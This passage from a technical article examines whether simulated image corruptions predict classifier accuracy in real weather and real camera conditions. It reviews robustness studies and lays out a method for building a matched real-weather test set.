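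ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A classifier that scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 73 per cent on the new set, where the curve predicts 70 per cent, has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

The main comparison used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Most training methods that helped with corruptions gave no benefit on the real sets beyond what came from higher standard accuracy. More training data sometimes helped a little, at best reducing the accuracy lost on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

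ImageNetV2 is a weak test of whether corruption scores predict accuracy in real weather, because its photographs aren't degraded. Standard accuracy also predicts accuracy on it almost perfectly, with an R² that rounds to 1.00, so there is hardly any effective robustness left for a corruption score to predict. None of the other real sets in the study is a weather set. They contain video frames, objects in varied scenes, and photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

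Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found several cases where training on altered images did help with real ones. Their ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, including paintings, toys and embroideries. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced its error on them from 63.9 to 53.2 per cent. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.0 per cent, so higher standard accuracy can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues also found that this training helped on ImageNet-R, by 11.2 points of effective robustness, but the two groups disagree about how far the result generalises.

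The closest evidence on corruptions comes from 1,000 blurry photographs that Basart and colleagues found on Flickr by searching for object names and the word "blurry". The table compares error rates on these photographs with the average error rate across ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
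| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The methods rank similarly on simulated and real blur, but they help less on real blur. Across eight versions of ResNet-50 in the study, leaving out one with adversarial training, the correlation between error on simulated blur and error on real blur is 0.96. Each point of error removed on simulated blur corresponds to about a third of a point on real blur. The best method removes 20 points of error on simulated blur and 7 on real blur.

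Training on altered images didn't help with every real change. Basart and colleagues also trained networks on Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in North America and tested them on French ones. The error rate rose from 27.2 to 56.7 per cent with ordinary training and from 26.6 to 55.4 per cent with AugMix. French shops differ in architecture, and blurring or recolouring pictures of North American ones doesn't imitate that difference.

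Mintun and colleagues propose that training on altered images helps with real photographs to the extent that a network represents the two similarly, which would fit both sides. The blur result is consistent with this, because AugMix overlays shifted copies of a picture, which resembles blur. Mintun and colleagues did not test the idea on real corruptions. Their distance measure needs a clean version of each corrupted picture, so applying it to real fog would require matched photographs like ACDC's.

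Laugros and colleagues built balanced sets of corruptions, taking three from each of their six groups. These sets predicted results on real images somewhat better than ImageNet-C did, with an average correlation of 0.75 against 0.70. The gain was largest on ImageNet-R, where the correlation rose from 0.565 to 0.707. ImageNet-C was the better predictor on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785.

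That correlation of 0.857 seems to contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between corruptions and ImageNetV2. The two studies used different networks, but they also measured robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy from the standard test. Their networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on extra data, and better networks often lose less accuracy on both kinds of image, so some of the high correlation may reflect general quality. A tester choosing among finished classifiers can still use this correlation, since general quality matters to the choice. But a developer who wants to know whether a training method adds robustness needs Taori and colleagues' stricter measure.

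### Photographing pictures again

Cameras are easier to test than weather, because a laboratory can control the light and the settings. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lamps on and off. They varied the ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and also used automatic exposure. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs whose noise, blur and bad exposure come from a real camera.

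An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 86.3 per cent of the original test pictures correctly. Its accuracy averaged 50.2 per cent across 27 manual camera settings and reached 80.1 per cent at the best setting. With automatic exposure, its accuracy was 32.2 per cent.

The study also found that a gain on ImageNet-C does not always carry over to ImageNet-ES. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment while fine-tuning a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7 to 57.4 per cent but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4 to 49.1. But a ResNet-50 whose original training included both methods scored 61.4 per cent over the manual settings, 11 points more than the ordinary version. That network had also trained on a larger image collection, so the extra data may account for the gain. Even so, the small loss after fine-tuning is only weak evidence that these methods fail with real cameras.

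ImageNet-ES also gives heavy weight to unusual camera settings. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) notes that ISO ranges from 200 to 12,800 in the ImageNet-ES validation photographs, compared with 50 to 3,200 in a collection of Flickr photographs. An average across the ImageNet-ES settings is therefore a stress-test result and doesn't represent performance on everyday photographs.

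Room lighting affects a screen less than a real object because a screen gives off its own light. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. They used the resulting 192,000 photographs, called ImageNet-ES Diverse, to test Lens. This method takes several shots at different settings and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. Lens appeared to be far better than automatic exposure.

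For *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues printed 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four ways, varying the print size and the zoom. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 classifiers.

| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Released set, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% |
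| Small prints | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large prints | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Enlarging a typical print from about 2 to 13 centimetres wide, with the same camera and lighting, raised accuracy by 32 points. With the larger prints, Lens no longer had an advantage in any of the four set-ups. It also had no advantage when Yuan and colleagues photographed four real objects, though four objects are too few to be conclusive.

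They suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the white page around each picture, which would leave the picture too dark. They can't confirm this without the uncropped photographs. Print quality, lighting and the camera itself could also have contributed.

The method of photography can also reverse a ranking of classifiers. With automatic exposure on the released photographs, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 26 per cent and the larger ResNet-152 scored 9. On the large, zoomed-in prints, the ResNet-152 scored 85 per cent and the ResNet-50 scored 72. Training against corruption seems to have helped most where printing and photographing had already destroyed fine detail. These figures come from only 20 pictures, but they show that rephotographing a picture can itself corrupt it. Photographing prints also cannot test fog properly, because every part of a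 flat print is at nearly the same distance from the camera.

### Building a real-weather check

Classification tests from 2025 and 2026 still rely mostly on simulated weather. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) tests traffic-sign classifiers on 3,334 pictures at each of five levels of snow and rain, but the pictures come from CURE-TSR, where software added the weather. CNS-Bench uses real bad-weather photographs only as a comparison for its generated ones. There seems to be no public classification set with matched pictures like those in ACDC.

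A tester can build a rough real-weather classification test by cropping the marked vehicles and people from driving photographs. *Robust Onion* (2026) describes two suitable collections, both made for object detection: BDD100K, with weather labels such as clear, rainy, snowy and foggy, and DAWN, which covers fog, rain, snow and sand. BDD100K has fewer bad-weather images than its size suggests. When the makers of ACDC inspected 10,000 of its images, only 1,346 showed fog, night, rain or snow.

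For a camera that is already in place, its own pictures are better. The tester needs four sets:

1. C, clear pictures from the camera.
2. C′, clear pictures from other days.
3. S, the pictures in C with simulated weather added.
4. R, real bad-weather pictures from the same camera.

Suppose accuracy is 92 per cent on the clear set C, 90 on the second clear set C′, 78 on the simulated set S and 71 on the real set R. The simulated loss is 14 points and the real loss is 21. The difference between the two clear sets suggests that about 2 of those 21 points could come from ordinary changes between days. That leaves about 19 points, so the simulation understates the loss by roughly 5.

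**Place, season and time.** With the French shopfronts, a change of country alone lowered the score by about 30 points, so the clear and foggy pictures should come from the same place. Even with one camera, fog may be most common on autumn mornings, when the sun is low and the trees are losing their leaves, so each foggy picture should have a clear partner from the same hour and, if possible, the same fortnight. Zoom, resolution and compression have to stay the same. The tester should let exposure and gain adjust to the weather, because that adjustment is part of what the test measures, but should record both.

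Weather also changes the mix of traffic, which can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose that in clear weather 80 per cent of the objects are cars and 20 per cent are cyclists, and the classifier gets 95 per cent of the cars and 70 per cent of the cyclists right. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. In fog it gets 90 per cent of the cars and 55 per cent of the cyclists right, but only 5 per cent of the objects are cyclists, so overall accuracy is still 88 per cent, an apparent loss of 2 points. With the clear-weather mix, accuracy in fog would be 83 per cent, a loss of 7 points.

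**Labels.** People labelling a foggy picture may be unable to see what it shows. If the tester throws such pictures out, the test loses its hardest cases and will underestimate the effect of fog. For moving objects, the tester can get the label from a later video frame or a second camera closer to the road, then mark the pictures that people couldn't recognise and report them separately.

Weather labels need checking as well. Ruck and colleagues used AI judges that classified only 91.7 per cent of real snow photographs as showing snow and only 93.3 per cent of real rain photographs as showing rain. Light snow can look like clear weather, and a drying road may show no sign of rain. A visibility sensor or rain gauge beside the camera is more reliable than a label based on appearance. The visibility sensor also lets the tester compare real and simulated fog at the same visibility.

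**Sample size.** A camera that records one frame per second through a three-hour fog produces 10,800 pictures, but they all show one fog. If each fog contributes m pictures and the results within a fog have a correlation of r, the sample is worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent pictures. With 20 fogs, 50 pictures from each and r = 0.1, the 1,000 pictures are worth about 170. At 80 per cent accuracy, the standard error is then 3.1 points instead of 1.3. Recording more fogs helps much more than taking more pictures of each.

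Ranking classifiers requires enough data to tell them apart. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* resampled the pictures thousands of times to classify each pair's order as preserved between artificial and real pictures, reversed or unresolved. All four models ranked in the same order on both sets, but only three of the six pairs were classified as preserved, and the other three were unresolved. In random groups of 76 artificial pictures, the same model always came first, but the full order matched the real one only 71 per cent of the time. Weather tests should resample whole fogs or storms, not single pictures.

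Estimating a correlation across classifiers requires many classifiers as well as many pictures. With ten independent classifiers, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.92. A tester with three candidates would do better to compare them in pairs than to calculate a correlation.

### When simulated and real results disagree

Before attributing a disagreement to the simulation, the tester should rule out a fault in the comparison. Wrong labels, different crops or a large gap between C and C′ could each cause a disagreement. If the margins of error are wide, there may be no real disagreement, and the tester should record more real weather.

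If the classifiers rank in the same order on simulated and real pictures but lose different amounts of accuracy, the simulation is still useful for choosing between them, but any operating limit should come from the real pictures. Where visibility readings exist, the tester can compare the simulated and real accuracy curves to see whether the simulation's error is constant or grows as the fog thickens.

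If a classifier loses more accuracy in real weather than in simulated weather, this suggests that the simulation leaves something out. For fog, this could be the extra noise from a higher camera gain, and for rain, drops on the lens or a wet road. Adding these to the simulated pictures one at a time shows which accounts for the difference. If the real loss is smaller, the simulated weather may be too heavy, or it may remove contrast from nearby objects that real fog leaves clear.

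A reversed ranking is more serious, because a buyer who relied on the simulation would choose the wrong classifier. If the reversal holds when the tester resamples whole weather events, the choice for a camera at that site should be based on the real result. The tester can often find a possible cause, such as small distant vehicles or glare from headlights, by looking at the pictures that only one classifier gets right. The simulation may still be the only evidence for fog thicker than any the camera has recorded, but after a reversal its ranking there deserves little trust.

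A simulator tuned to match real pictures needs to be checked against different real pictures. Splitting frames at random would put nearly identical pictures of the same fog in both the tuning and test sets. It is better to tune the simulator on some fog episodes and keep several whole episodes, preferably from another month, for the final comparison.
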